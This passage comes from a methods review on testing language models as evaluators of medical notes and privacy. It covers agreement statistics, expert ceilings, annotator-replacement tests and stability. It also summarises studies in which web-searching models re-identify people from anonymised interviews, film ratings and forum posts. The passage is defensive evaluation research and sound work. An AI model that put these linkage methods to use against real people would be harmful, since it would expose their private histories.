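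| Balanced sample | 48 | 2 | 1 | 49 | 97% | 0.94 |

In the ordinary sample, the expert flags 3% of the texts and the model flags 2%. By luck alone they would agree on

0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951

of the texts, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.39. In the balanced sample, luck accounts for only half of the agreement, and kappa is (0.97 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.94.

The 97% agreement is misleading here, rather than the low kappa. A model that never flagged anything would also agree with the expert on 97 of the 100 ordinary texts, but its kappa would be 0. The model in the table found one of the three texts that the expert considered identifying. With only three such texts, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

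However, kappa and alpha both change with the mix of texts, even when the model stays the same. In the balanced sample, the model catches 96% of the identifying texts and clears 98% of the others. If it did equally well on an archive in which 3% of texts are identifying, kappa would fall from 0.94 to about 0.73. Kappas from different hospitals therefore can't be compared directly. The remedy is to include plenty of identifying texts in the test and to report the four counts, from which readers can work out both rates.

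Kappa is undefined when both raters give every text the same single answer, because *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are then both 1 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. This can easily happen in quality checks, where most items pass. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes reports of rare-disease cases from clinical notes. To build the test set, the researchers had a model turn published reports back into notes. Human reviewers checked 632 of these cases for accuracy and for how rare the disease was, and kept 584, or 92%. If two flawless reviewers double-checked ten of the 632 cases at random, there would be a 45% chance that none deserved rejection, in which case the reviewers would agree completely but kappa would be undefined.

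### The expert ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so a model's agreement with experts should be compared with the *expert ceiling*, the level of agreement among experts on the same texts, rather than with perfect agreement. Li and colleagues give two examples from large medical benchmarks. In MedHELM, which involved 49 clinicians, the intraclass correlation was 0.43 between clinicians and 0.47 between a panel of models and the clinicians. The panel agreed with the clinicians about as much as another clinician would have, even though 0.47 looks low by itself. In HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians, agreement measured by F1 score ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians and from 0.57 to 0.71 between a model and physicians.

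When experts often disagree with each other, though, a model that matches their level of agreement offers only weak reassurance. The experts may disagree because the cases are hard, or because the rubric is vague and everyone is guessing. The studies in the review reported agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks, so low agreement is not inevitable in medicine.

The ceiling also depends on whether the model is compared with one expert or with the average of several. Suppose each expert's rating is the right answer plus independent random error, and any two experts correlate at 0.43. Averaging cancels much of the error, so a single expert would correlate at about 0.58 with the average of five others. A model that correlates at 0.50 with that average is doing worse than a typical expert would, even though 0.50 is higher than the correlation between two experts. A fair test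 compares the model and each expert with the same standard, and leaves an expert's own ratings out of the average that expert is compared with.

Categories can't be averaged, so researchers often use the majority answer, which can be dangerous for privacy. If two specialists judge Kowalska's note safe and a third notices the ferry, the majority answer is "safe", and a model that misses the ferry gets full marks. Li and colleagues recommend that experts settle such disagreements by structured discussion instead of a vote. In a privacy test, one expert who can point to an identifying detail should be enough to reopen the case.

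### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics has a natural passing score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test, in which a model can replace an expert if it represents the other experts in the group about as well as that expert does.

1. At least three experts and the model rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts.
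2. The evaluator sets one expert aside. For each text, the evaluator scores how closely that expert's rating matches the ratings of the remaining experts, and how closely the model's rating does.
3. The evaluator computes two shares: the texts on which the model did at least as well as the expert, and the texts on which the expert did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether the model's share is greater than the expert's share minus a margin, ε. The margin is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
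5. The evaluator repeats this for every expert and corrects the p-values for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose that over 100 texts, the model matches the other experts better than Dr C does on 8, Dr C matches them better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.88 and Dr C's is 0.92. On the same ratings, the model wins with a margin of 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.09).

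The margin therefore often decides the result. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values on ten datasets with four models. Nearly every model passed above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, they suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves more. They also accept other values if the researcher justifies them, for instance by how serious mistakes would be. A hospital can't take back a patient's history once it is released, so it has good reason to choose a value well below 0.2.

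Another weakness of the basic test is that a model can pass by giving the most common answer every time. In one dataset of news summaries, 89% of the experts' consistency ratings were 5. A small model, Mistral-7B, passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly 5s. Across the whole dataset, its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues therefore offer a version that gives rare ratings more weight. Testing a privacy evaluator would require this version, because otherwise a model that calls every text safe could pass.

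The results also varied by criterion. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed the test on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A hospital should likewise test diagnosis and privacy separately, and perhaps test occupations and unusual events separately.

If only one expert is available, the evaluator can recruit non-experts and test whether the model agrees with the expert more closely than they do. Passing this test shows only that the model is a better substitute for the expert than those non-experts are, and the test is easy to pass if the non-experts are poor judges.

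A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to rate every text. It repeatedly draws a random set of texts with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the evaluator must be able to rule out a fall in alpha to 0.56 or below.

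About 100 texts were often enough. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results depended heavily on the task, and none of the datasets involved diagnosis or re-identification. In one dataset, every image had a known right answer. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the humans on it, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

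Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the margin grows as people disagree more. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. In the test, two of the three ratings still come from people, which dilutes the model's systematic errors. A hospital can't count on that dilution even after a meaningful pass, because in use the model usually works alone.

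### Texts with more than one defensible rating

Both versions of the test treat each rating as the only answer the rater considers right. But a psychiatrist may think that either a 2 or a 3 on Lim and Kim's scale would suit a text, and write down 3 because the form allows only one number. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such forced choices can lead evaluators to select the wrong model.

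Suppose that 70 of 100 texts are clear and the other 30 could reasonably count as either identifying or safe. Model A judges all the clear texts correctly and rates the other 30 as borderline. When it has to choose, it answers "identifying" on those 30, while the experts, who also find them borderline, answer "safe". Its agreement with the experts is 70%. Model B gets 20 of the clear texts wrong but happens to answer "safe" on the 30 borderline ones, so its agreement is 80%. If the hospital chooses the model with the higher agreement, it will pick Model B, even though Model A is better.

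The remedy is to have the experts and the model mark every rating that seems reasonable, and to compare these *response sets*. Guerdan and colleagues tested this method against the usual one across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. They found that the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives three reasons why human ratings of the same text differ: raters interpret the task differently, make mistakes, or choose differently when they must pick one of several reasonable answers. The hospital learns something about the text only from the differences in interpretation. The paper treats the share of raters who must choose an answer before it counts as a policy decision. With five experts, a hospital could treat a text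 as risky if at least one of them considers a rating of 3 or higher reasonable. It would then have to check whether the model's ratings lead to the same release decisions as the experts' ratings under that rule.

### Setting a margin

Calderon and colleagues' test checks for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the model is not worse than an expert by more than a set margin. *Equivalence* is stricter because it requires that the two not differ by more than that margin in either direction. A hospital that releases texts based on a fixed cutoff needs the model's scores to be equivalent in level to an expert's, since a model that is too harsh withholds useful texts and one that is too lenient releases dangerous ones.

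Lim and Kim's diagnostic results needed an equivalence test, which works as follows. Suppose the hospital decides that an average difference of up to 0.25 points between the model and the experts would be harmless. The model and the experts rate the same 100 texts, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the standard error is 0.1. If the model scores 0.15 points lower on average, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.01. The interval extends below −0.25, so the hospital has not shown equivalence. It would need about 140 texts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true average difference were zero.

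The model's average score can match the experts' even if it gives one patient the score another should have, so the hospital also needs a limit on the error it fears most. For privacy, that error is missing a text that identifies a patient. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 5% of these texts, the hospital must test it on 59 of them and find no misses. If 3% of the texts in an archive are identifying, a random sample would need about 2,000 texts to include that many, which is another reason to add identifying texts deliberately. If the model fails because its scores are consistently too low, the hospital may be able to correct them with a sample of expert ratings.

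### Testing stability

A model's agreement with experts may change from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave model judges the same material repeatedly and found that the scores varied so much that, in the worst case, they were almost arbitrary. The simplest check is to run every text several times with identical settings. If the hospital releases every text that scores below 3, a text that scores 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 would be released on some runs and withheld on others.

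The evaluator should then test whether details that ought not to matter change the model's judgements. When the model compares two rewrites, it should see them in both orders, and the evaluator should count a preference only if the model chooses the same rewrite both times. Lim and Kim randomised the order, which stops a bias towards the first text from helping either method overall but does not show whether the model has that bias. The evaluator can also usefully reword the instructions, alter the layout and use a different scale. Li and colleagues suggest that scores should vary by less than 5% when the order or scale changes, and should correlate with length at less than 0.2 among texts of equal quality. They present these limits as starting points, not established standards. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, three tested the effect of order, one tested length and none tested format.

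*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tests a model used as an evaluator by changing a text's spacing, paraphrasing it, lengthening or shortening it, and submitting exact copies. The software can also rewrite a text so that the correct verdict reverses, which helps detect a model that gives the same verdict regardless of what the text says. Dev and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that none was reliable throughout.

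Their more specific conclusion, that layout disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does, is doubtful. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the models gave the expected score to 35–53% of the essays with altered layout and to 60% of the paraphrased ones. But they gave it to only 38% of the exact copies, so most of the errors can't be due to layout. The tool compares each score with the expected one, which mixes inaccuracy with instability. An evaluator should also compare it with the model's own score for the unaltered text. On a set of answers to requests that could threaten public safety, paraphrasing disturbed the models more than layout did. Most of these tests used about ten texts, so a single text could shift a result by ten percentage points. The most worrying result was that when the tool rewrote answers in the public-safety set so that the verdict should reverse, the models gave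 the correct new verdict only half the time.

Stability over months also matters, because companies update and withdraw models. None of the 49 healthcare studies tested it. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, regularly rerunning a set of cases with known answers, and investigating any change in performance of more than 5%. They recommend repeating the whole validation when the version changes, as it must for anyone who relied on GPT-5.

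## Testing privacy by having the model try to identify the person

A hospital can test privacy by giving the model the rewritten note, asking it to name the patient, and checking the answer against the hospital's own records. It can do this instead of collecting privacy ratings and comparing them with experts' ratings. The result depends on whom the model is imitating and what that person would know.

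### Choosing whom to imitate

| Reader | What the reader knows | What the evaluator gives the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Whatever is public | Web search |
| Acquaintance | A few facts about the patient's life | Those facts, in different words |
| Relative or colleague | A lot about the person, little about the treatment | A profile of the person, written without consulting the note |
| Treating clinician | The clinical history, and perhaps the hospital's records | A clinical summary or a patient database |

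The UK's data protection regulator uses the term *motivated intruder* for a determined and competent stranger who works from public sources. A model with web search can play this role well because it can consult the same sources. But it is a poor substitute for Anna Kowalska's twin sister, who knows things about Anna that aren't on any website. The evaluator has to give the model that knowledge, and what the test measures depends largely on which facts the evaluator chooses.

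Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, show how much a little extra information can help an attacker who already knows who the patient is and wants to learn a diagnosis. They trained a language model on 378,035 family-practice notes with the names left in. They then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient and checked whether the notes it generated revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including depression and HIV. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

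| What the attacker knows | Mean AUROC | Lead over similar patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus the name and some medication | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Testing with only public facts reveals almost nothing, but the AUROC rises sharply when the test includes details that anyone holding an appointment reminder might have. It reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, although these figures cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

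The right-hand column shows a control that other privacy tests could include. A model may succeed because it remembers a text from its training, and its success is then weak evidence of what a human reader could do. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore ran the same test on patients of similar age and sex whose notes the model had never seen. The same concern applies to anyone who tests on published cases, as Lim and Kim did.

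### What to tell a simulated insider

Suppose the hospital has two rewrites of Kowalska's note. Version A changes her age, her job, the wording and the order of the symptoms, but keeps the ferry and the twin sister. Version B follows the original almost sentence by sentence, down to the two hours of sleep, but replaces the ferry with "an accident" and drops the job and the twin.

If the evaluator shows the model the full original and asks which version reveals who the patient is, the model will probably choose B, because B is nearly a paraphrase. This tests similarity, and it is how Lim and Kim set up GPT-5 as an insider. Suppose instead that the evaluator tells the model only what a neighbour might know: Anna was on the ferry that ran aground, she has a twin, and she hasn't been herself since. The evaluator then asks the model to find her note in a file of 200 rewritten ones. The model can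 find version A, but version B contains almost no clues it can use. This tests linkage, which ranks the two versions in the opposite order and is much closer to what could happen after the hospital releases the file.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) automates a test of this kind. The test draws three facts at random from an original record, paraphrases them, and searches the sanitised collection for the best match. A model then compares the matching record with the original to see how much else it reveals. In the paper's example, an acquaintance knows that a woman attends a book club, lost her job as a physical therapist three months ago and sleeps in. One sanitised record mentions a weekly social gathering, a job lost a few months earlier and late mornings. If the acquaintance links this record to the woman, they also learn about her low mood, weight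 gain and marijuana use.

Xin and colleagues found 74% of the information still available after a commercial tool had removed identifiers from a set of medical cases. A small model scored the overlap on a three-point scale, and the 74% is an average of those scores, not an exact share of the facts that survived. The cases were exam questions about invented patients, so the test measured links between records and could not identify anyone.

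Drawing the facts at random is convenient but unrealistic, since it may give a "neighbour" the number of hours Kowalska sleeps. A hospital would do better to sort the facts by who could know them and to vary how many it supplies. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, varied the number of facts in a test using film ratings that Netflix once released without names. They gave models a few of one user's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked them to find that user among 1,000 anonymous histories. With two ratings, GPT-5 found 79% of the users and Claude 4.5 found 53%. With four, both found about 95% or more. An algorithm from the 2000s found between 56% and 60% with two ratings but, unlike the models, needed an expert to design it for the task.

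The file should contain many similar notes, because with only two candidates, blind guessing succeeds half the time. For some of the people described, it should contain no matching note. Otherwise a model that always picks the closest match will look better than it is.

### What a success proves

If a model names the patient correctly, the text can identify the patient, unless the model made a lucky guess or had memorized the answer. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this kind of identification on real people. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, including 125 with scientists, with some identifying details removed. Li selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication and had a model with web search look for it. The model found the publication in six cases. Some were theses,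 which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Li had picked the 24 interviews most likely to be traceable, so six out of 24 is not the rate for interviews in general. Six out of all 125 is under 5%, and scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names. Most patients don't, although other public sources could help identify them. For example, a local newspaper may well have listed the passengers on a ferry.

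Even when the model names someone, a person who knows the right answer has to confirm the match. Li's model gave seven matches with high confidence, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their model named 11 people, but two of the names did not fit what the interviewee had said. Lermen and colleagues count the other nine as correct but acknowledge that they cannot fully verify them. A hospital testing its own notes can check the model's answers more reliably because it knows which patient each note describes.

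### What a failure leaves open

A model's failure to identify someone proves much less than a success. In *DIRI* (2024), Morris, Campion and colleagues trained a model to match the notes of heart-failure patients in New York with a database of several thousand patients. After the best of three de-identification tools had processed the notes, the model still matched 9% of them correctly. The other 91% are not necessarily safe, because the model can miss a patient even when the note contains identifying details. When the team examined notes from which the tools had removed very little, they found that the model had matched some to the wrong patient with great confidence, and about half of those still contained an address, a birth date or a record number.

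The same model had identified only 5% of patients early in its development. Its accuracy reached 90% after the team chose more informative notes and let the model read four times as much of each. A team that stopped at the early version could have reported that 95% of patients could not be identified from their notes.

The choice of attacker matters as well, as Li, Wen and Li (2026) found in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*. They ran an attack on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 in which the evidence pointed to a particular person or a small group. They then rewrote these interviews with several methods. Their own, AURA, has a model look for details that could help a web search, mask them, and write less revealing replacements. Three models with web search tried to identify the interviewees from the rewritten texts:

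| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes names and similar identifiers | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| AURA, run with GPT-4.1 | 4 of 53 | 6 of 53 | 0 of 53 | 72.0% |
| AURA, run with Qwen3.5-27B | 4 of 53 | 7 of 53 | 0 of 53 | 76.0% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 of 53 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 53 | 0.0% |

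"Content preserved" is the share of links between an interviewee's background and something they said that a reader could still recover. Random replacement (bottom row) defeated every attacker, but a blank page would too, so an attack test also needs to measure how much content is preserved.

An evaluator who tested AURA with Gemini alone would have seen no successes in 53 attempts, and the usual calculation would put the true identification rate below about 5.5%. But GPT-5.4-mini identified seven of the texts written with Qwen, or 13%. The 5.5% limit accounts for chance in the choice of texts, but it applies only to Gemini as the attacker. GPT-5.4-mini also beat GPT-5.1 on almost every method, so an evaluator can't assume that the larger model is more dangerous. However, these 53 interviews were the most exposed in the collection, so seven in 53 would be far too high an estimate for an ordinary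 set of texts.

A failure to identify someone can also go out of date as new information is published. The match that Li rejected seems to concern a project that was still under review, and the same search may succeed once the paper is published. A patient's note could likewise become identifiable if she later gives an interview about the ferry. When a hospital reports that a model failed to identify its patients, it should therefore state which model it used, what tools and facts the model had, how many attempts were made and when.

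### Refusals are not evidence of safety

Models sometimes decline to identify people because of their training or instructions, so a refusal gives the hospital no evidence about how identifiable the note is. To measure the effect of the request itself, Ko and colleagues varied it and kept the data the same. They built pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. When they asked for an ordinary analysis, GPT-5 connected that person's two records in 13% of cases. When they asked it to find the person, it connected them in 85%. After they added an instruction to protect privacy, the figure fell to zero.

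Claude 4.5 linked the records in 77% of cases even when the request was only for an analysis. The privacy instruction made linking rare, but when the request named a target, it also reduced the model's success at the legitimate part of the task from 99% to 45%. An evaluator who saw only the low linkage rate could wrongly conclude that the text had become safe, when the model had become worse at the task.

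Lermen and colleagues report 22 "refusals or abstentions" among their 33 scientists without separating the two. The model's success rate was 27% if it tried all 33 and gave up on 22, but 82% if it refused those 22 and tried only 11, and these are very different estimates of how exposed the interviews are. A hospital should count refusals separately and give the refused notes to another model, as a real attacker would. Li, Wen and Li observed no refusals from any of their three attackers, and Li found that existing safeguards did not reliably prevent the attack.

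### From forum accounts to patient records

Lermen and colleagues also ran a larger web-search test on people whose names they already knew, 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the summary to a model with web search. The model correctly named 226 users (67%), gave a wrong name for 25 and gave no name for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. The test cost $1 to $4 per person. In a separate experiment with a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, a system built on language models matched 45% of users while keeping 99% of its answers correct. An older matching technique matched 0.1% at the same accuracy.

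People who link to their LinkedIn page are probably not trying hard to stay anonymous, so Lermen and colleagues expect a lower success rate with other users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, but a smaller share of the model's names would then be correct. In the experiment, the model named the right person for 67% of users and the wrong one for 7.4%, so 90% of its names were correct. If it found only a fifth as many people elsewhere and made wrong guesses at the same rate, about 64% of its names would be correct. The other 36% would link one person's posts, or one patient's psychiatric history, to somebody else.

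Medical notes contain much less that can be searched for on the web, and the results so far are less dramatic. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, took 222,949 notes from a New York hospital and removed identifiers with standard software. They trained a small language model to guess six things from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note. They assumed that an attacker had the complete list of patients and picked at random among those who fitted the model's guesses. At best, the attacker would choose the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for one who always guessed the most common answers. The diagnosis alone predicted the borough slightly better than chance.

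Jiang and colleagues extrapolate from the 0.34% to more than 800,000 exposed city dwellers in the United States. This does not follow, because their six attributes allow at most 5,760 combinations. An average of 48,000 of the 278 million people in their calculation would share each combination, so a random pick among them would almost always be wrong. But the 0.34% also doesn't show how often a stronger attacker would succeed. Their model was tiny by current standards and reduced every note to six attributes, so it would not have used the ferry.

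An attacker may also try to recover a deleted detail without learning the patient's name. Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, study software that strips sensitive details from text before an AI agent passes it on. They blanked out a value and had a model pick the original from four values of the same kind. Where their strongest detector had removed the value, the model was right 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is equivalent to knowing 52% of the answers and guessing the rest. Much larger models did barely better.

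Ma and colleagues also had a person read stripped texts, without knowing which method had produced them, and judge whether a reader could still learn a given fact. The person thought so for every fact in the untouched texts and for between 24% and 53% after treatment, depending on the method, though each method had only 17 items. These rates also measure something different from the 64%, because the human reader had no list of possible answers. A stranger wouldn't have one either, but an insider often would, such as a colleague who wonders which of four teachers a note describes. The attack's clear advantage as a measurement is that the researchers could count its correct answers. When a model instead gave its opinion on the human reader's question, it agreed with that reader barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.09), whereas a second person reached a kappa of 0.74.

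### Tests with real insiders

The physicians whom Meystre and colleagues tested in Salt Lake City identified none of their 86 recent patients. The 188 interviews produced five false alarms, all from three doctors who had each spent only two weeks on the wards in the previous six months. The five senior physicians who had worked there full-time never claimed to recognise anyone. Perhaps someone who has seen many similar cases is less likely to think that a scan or a treatment points to one patient.

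Clinicians are better at identifying patients when they can look things up. Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015), in *Is it possible to recover personal health information*, gave six readers 60 documents from a French hospital. Software had replaced most of the identifiers with invented ones, but about a tenth of the originals remained. The readers were three outside researchers, two developers of the software and a clinician from the hospital. The readers identified no patients using search engines and telephone directories, although one outside researcher worked out which hospital it was. The clinician, who could also query the hospital's record system, identified two patients, in 20 and 30 minutes.

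Those were the two patients with 15 documents each in the collection. Grouin and colleagues conclude that privacy holds when a reader has only one document per patient. That conclusion is too strong, because the clinician tried only a few of the single documents and spent at most 30 minutes on each. As with a model, the clinician's failure to identify a patient does not show that the patient can't be identified.

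Neither team had a model attempt the same texts, so there is no direct comparison between real and simulated insiders. But the results suggest how a simulated insider could mislead. The Salt Lake City physicians couldn't always name a patient they thought they remembered, whereas a model given the full original can consult every detail, so it probably overestimates what a treating clinician would recognise from memory. It may also underestimate what a clinician could identify by checking a suspicion against thousands of files in the record system.

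A hospital could make the comparison itself. Before reading any rewritten notes, clinicians would write down what they remember about some recent patients. The hospital would give these recollections to the model, and the clinicians and the model would each look for those patients in the same file. If the model found every patient the clinicians found, it would be a reasonable substitute for them on later files.

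Relatives are harder to imitate. Grouin and colleagues write that they could not devise an adequate test for them, and suggest that a relative's chance of recognising a patient might be similar to a doctor's. This is doubtful, because the physicians had to search their memory of everyone they had treated, whereas Kowalska's sister would have one person in mind and would only have to decide whether the note was about Anna. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, naming the target raised the success rate of o4-mini, the weakest of the three models, from 48% to 72%, and Claude 4.5's from 92% to 98%, while GPT-5's stayed at 85%.

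To test whether a relative could recognize a patient, the evaluator should give the model a profile of one person and a single rewritten note, and ask whether the note describes that person. Half of the notes should describe someone else. Patients who agree to take part could supply the profiles by describing what their families know about them. Some might also agree to let a relative read the rewritten note, so the hospital could test whether a real relative recognizes the patient without a privacy breach.

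## Asking the model how private a text is

Asking a model to score a text's privacy from 1 to 5 is much simpler than an identification test because it takes a single prompt. The score has no answer key, so researchers compare it with people's scores. The result depends on which people they ask and on whether they compare the model's score with people's average score or with each person's score separately.

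### 677 people, 13 models and 250 texts

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, had members of the public and a range of models rate the same texts. They took 25 texts from each of ten collections, including tweets, restaurant reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, medical questions, and posts about mental health and legal trouble. People and models used the same scale:

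| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, harmless | No private information and no direct or indirect identifiers |
| 2, mostly not private | Perhaps some indirect identifiers |
| 3, somewhat private | Some identifiers; somewhat personal |
| 4, very private | Several identifiers; clearly personal |
| 5, extremely private | Highly sensitive, for example with direct identifiers; clearly not for publication |

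The 677 participants came from 45 countries. Each rated 20 texts, so each text received more than 50 ratings on average. The 13 models ranged from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ones small enough to run on a phone. Each model rated every text five times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The human ratings cost £2,031 and the model ratings less than $20.

| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
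|---|---|
| All 677 people | 0.39 |
| All 13 models | 0.58 |
| The 7 commercial models | 0.84 |
| The 3 OpenAI models | 0.98 |
| The 6 models that anyone can download | 0.37 |
| The 2 largest of those 6 | 0.83 |
| The 2 smallest of those 6 | 0.13 |

People often disagreed about how private a text was, and more educated people did not agree more. The 51 participants with doctorates had an alpha of only 0.22. The larger models agreed with one another much more than people did, while the smallest models agreed barely more than chance would predict.

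### The average person and the individual

Meisenbacher and colleagues found that the models matched the average human rating of a text much better than they matched individual people's ratings. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same 250 texts with a newer model, Mistral Large 3. Its alpha was 0.72 with the average rating and 0.50 with individual ratings.

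Both results can be true because the average may be a rating that no reader gave. Suppose half the readers give Anna Kowalska's note a 2 because it doesn't name her, and the other half give it a 4 because it describes her nightmares. The average is 3, so a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but disagrees with every reader.

Mistral Large 3 represents the average reader somewhat better than a typical participant does, roughly estimated. The model's 0.72 is a correlation with people's average rating, while the 0.39 among people is between individuals. As with panels of experts, anyone's ratings fit an average better than they fit another person's. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.39, one person's would correlate at about 0.6 with the average of 50 others, which is a fairer comparison for the model's 0.72.

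Meisenbacher and colleagues also report an average alpha of 0.54 between pairs of people. Loiseau and colleagues conclude from this that a model disagrees with individuals about as much as they disagree with one another. The figure is weak support for that conclusion, because each participant saw only 20 of the 250 texts, so two participants shared fewer than two texts on average, far too few to measure their agreement. The 0.39 is more trustworthy because it draws on all the ratings at once.

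### Sensitive or identifiable?

The models gave the texts an average score of 2.6, and people gave them 2.4. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models tend to overestimate how private a text is. In their results, the overestimate comes mainly from the four smallest models, which averaged between 2.9 and 3.6. The other nine averaged about 2.3, slightly below the human average.

The larger models' scores differed more clearly from people's on particular kinds of text. GPT-4o gave all 25 tweets the lowest score, while people gave them 1.6 on average. On posts from a mental-health forum, people averaged 3.2, every model averaged at least that, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 4.5. A hospital that rates psychiatric histories this way should expect high scores even if nobody could recognise the patients.

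The participants' explanations show why. Some looked for names and places, some went by the topic, and some imagined how embarrassed the writer would be. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". The models nearly always considered both how sensitive a text was and how identifiable the writer was, and the scale encourages this by mixing the two. The models gave an Enron email with names and private telephone numbers 4.2, and people gave it 3.8. A long post about obsessive-compulsive disorder and violent intrusive thoughts, without a name, town or employer, scored 4.7 from the models and 4.1 from people.

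A high privacy score may mean that exposure would hurt the patient, or that exposure is likely. De-identification reduces only the likelihood. A hospital should ask the model about harm and likelihood separately, because a note about nightmares remains sensitive even after all the details that identify the patient are removed.

Loiseau and colleagues provide a test of what such scores respond to. They trained a small model to reproduce Mistral Large 3's ratings, so that an organisation could rate confidential texts on its own computers instead of sending them to an outside company. They then applied it to 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which experts had marked the identifying details:

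| Version of the judgments | Mean privacy score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.25 |
| 1,612 direct identifiers blanked out | 2.91 |
| 19,197 quasi-identifiers blanked out | 3.02 |
| Both blanked out | 1.39 |
| 30% of words blanked out at random | 3.56 |

The large drop after full masking is encouraging, but the score should not have risen in the bottom row, where words were deleted at random. Random deletion may fail to protect a person, but it can't make the person easier to identify. The score may have risen because a heavily censored document looks secret. Loiseau and colleagues instead read the result as a sign that the model distinguishes useful masking from useless masking.

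### Five models that agreed with one another

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, asked people and language models to judge how an AI assistant handles private information. In each of 90 scenarios, someone asks the assistant to do a task, such as answering an email, using material that contains private details. GPT-5 wrote the replies. Each of 94 American users rated the replies in five scenarios, answering three questions about helpfulness and four about privacy, including whether the reply respected privacy norms and whether it respected the user's own preferences. Five models answered the same questions five times per scenario.

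The users mostly approved of the replies, but they often disagreed with each other about the same reply (alpha = 0.36). One reply included children's names in a message to a childcare support network. Three users thought this violated privacy norms, and two thought the names were relevant to the request. In 30% of scenarios, users chose opposite ends of the scale when asked about privacy norms.

The models were much more uniform. Each one's alpha with itself across its five runs was at least 0.88, and the alpha across all the models' runs was 0.78. Their average ratings correlated with the users' average ratings as follows:

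| Questions | GPT-5 | Qwen-3 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.3 | Mistral 7B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Helpfulness | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

These correlations probably pool several questions. Wu and colleagues report p < 0.001 for a correlation of 0.24, but with only 90 data points the p-value would be about 0.02. If so, part of a model's correlation could come from matching people's tendency to answer some questions more favourably than others, even if the model didn't identify which replies were worse.

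### Why agreement among models is not validity

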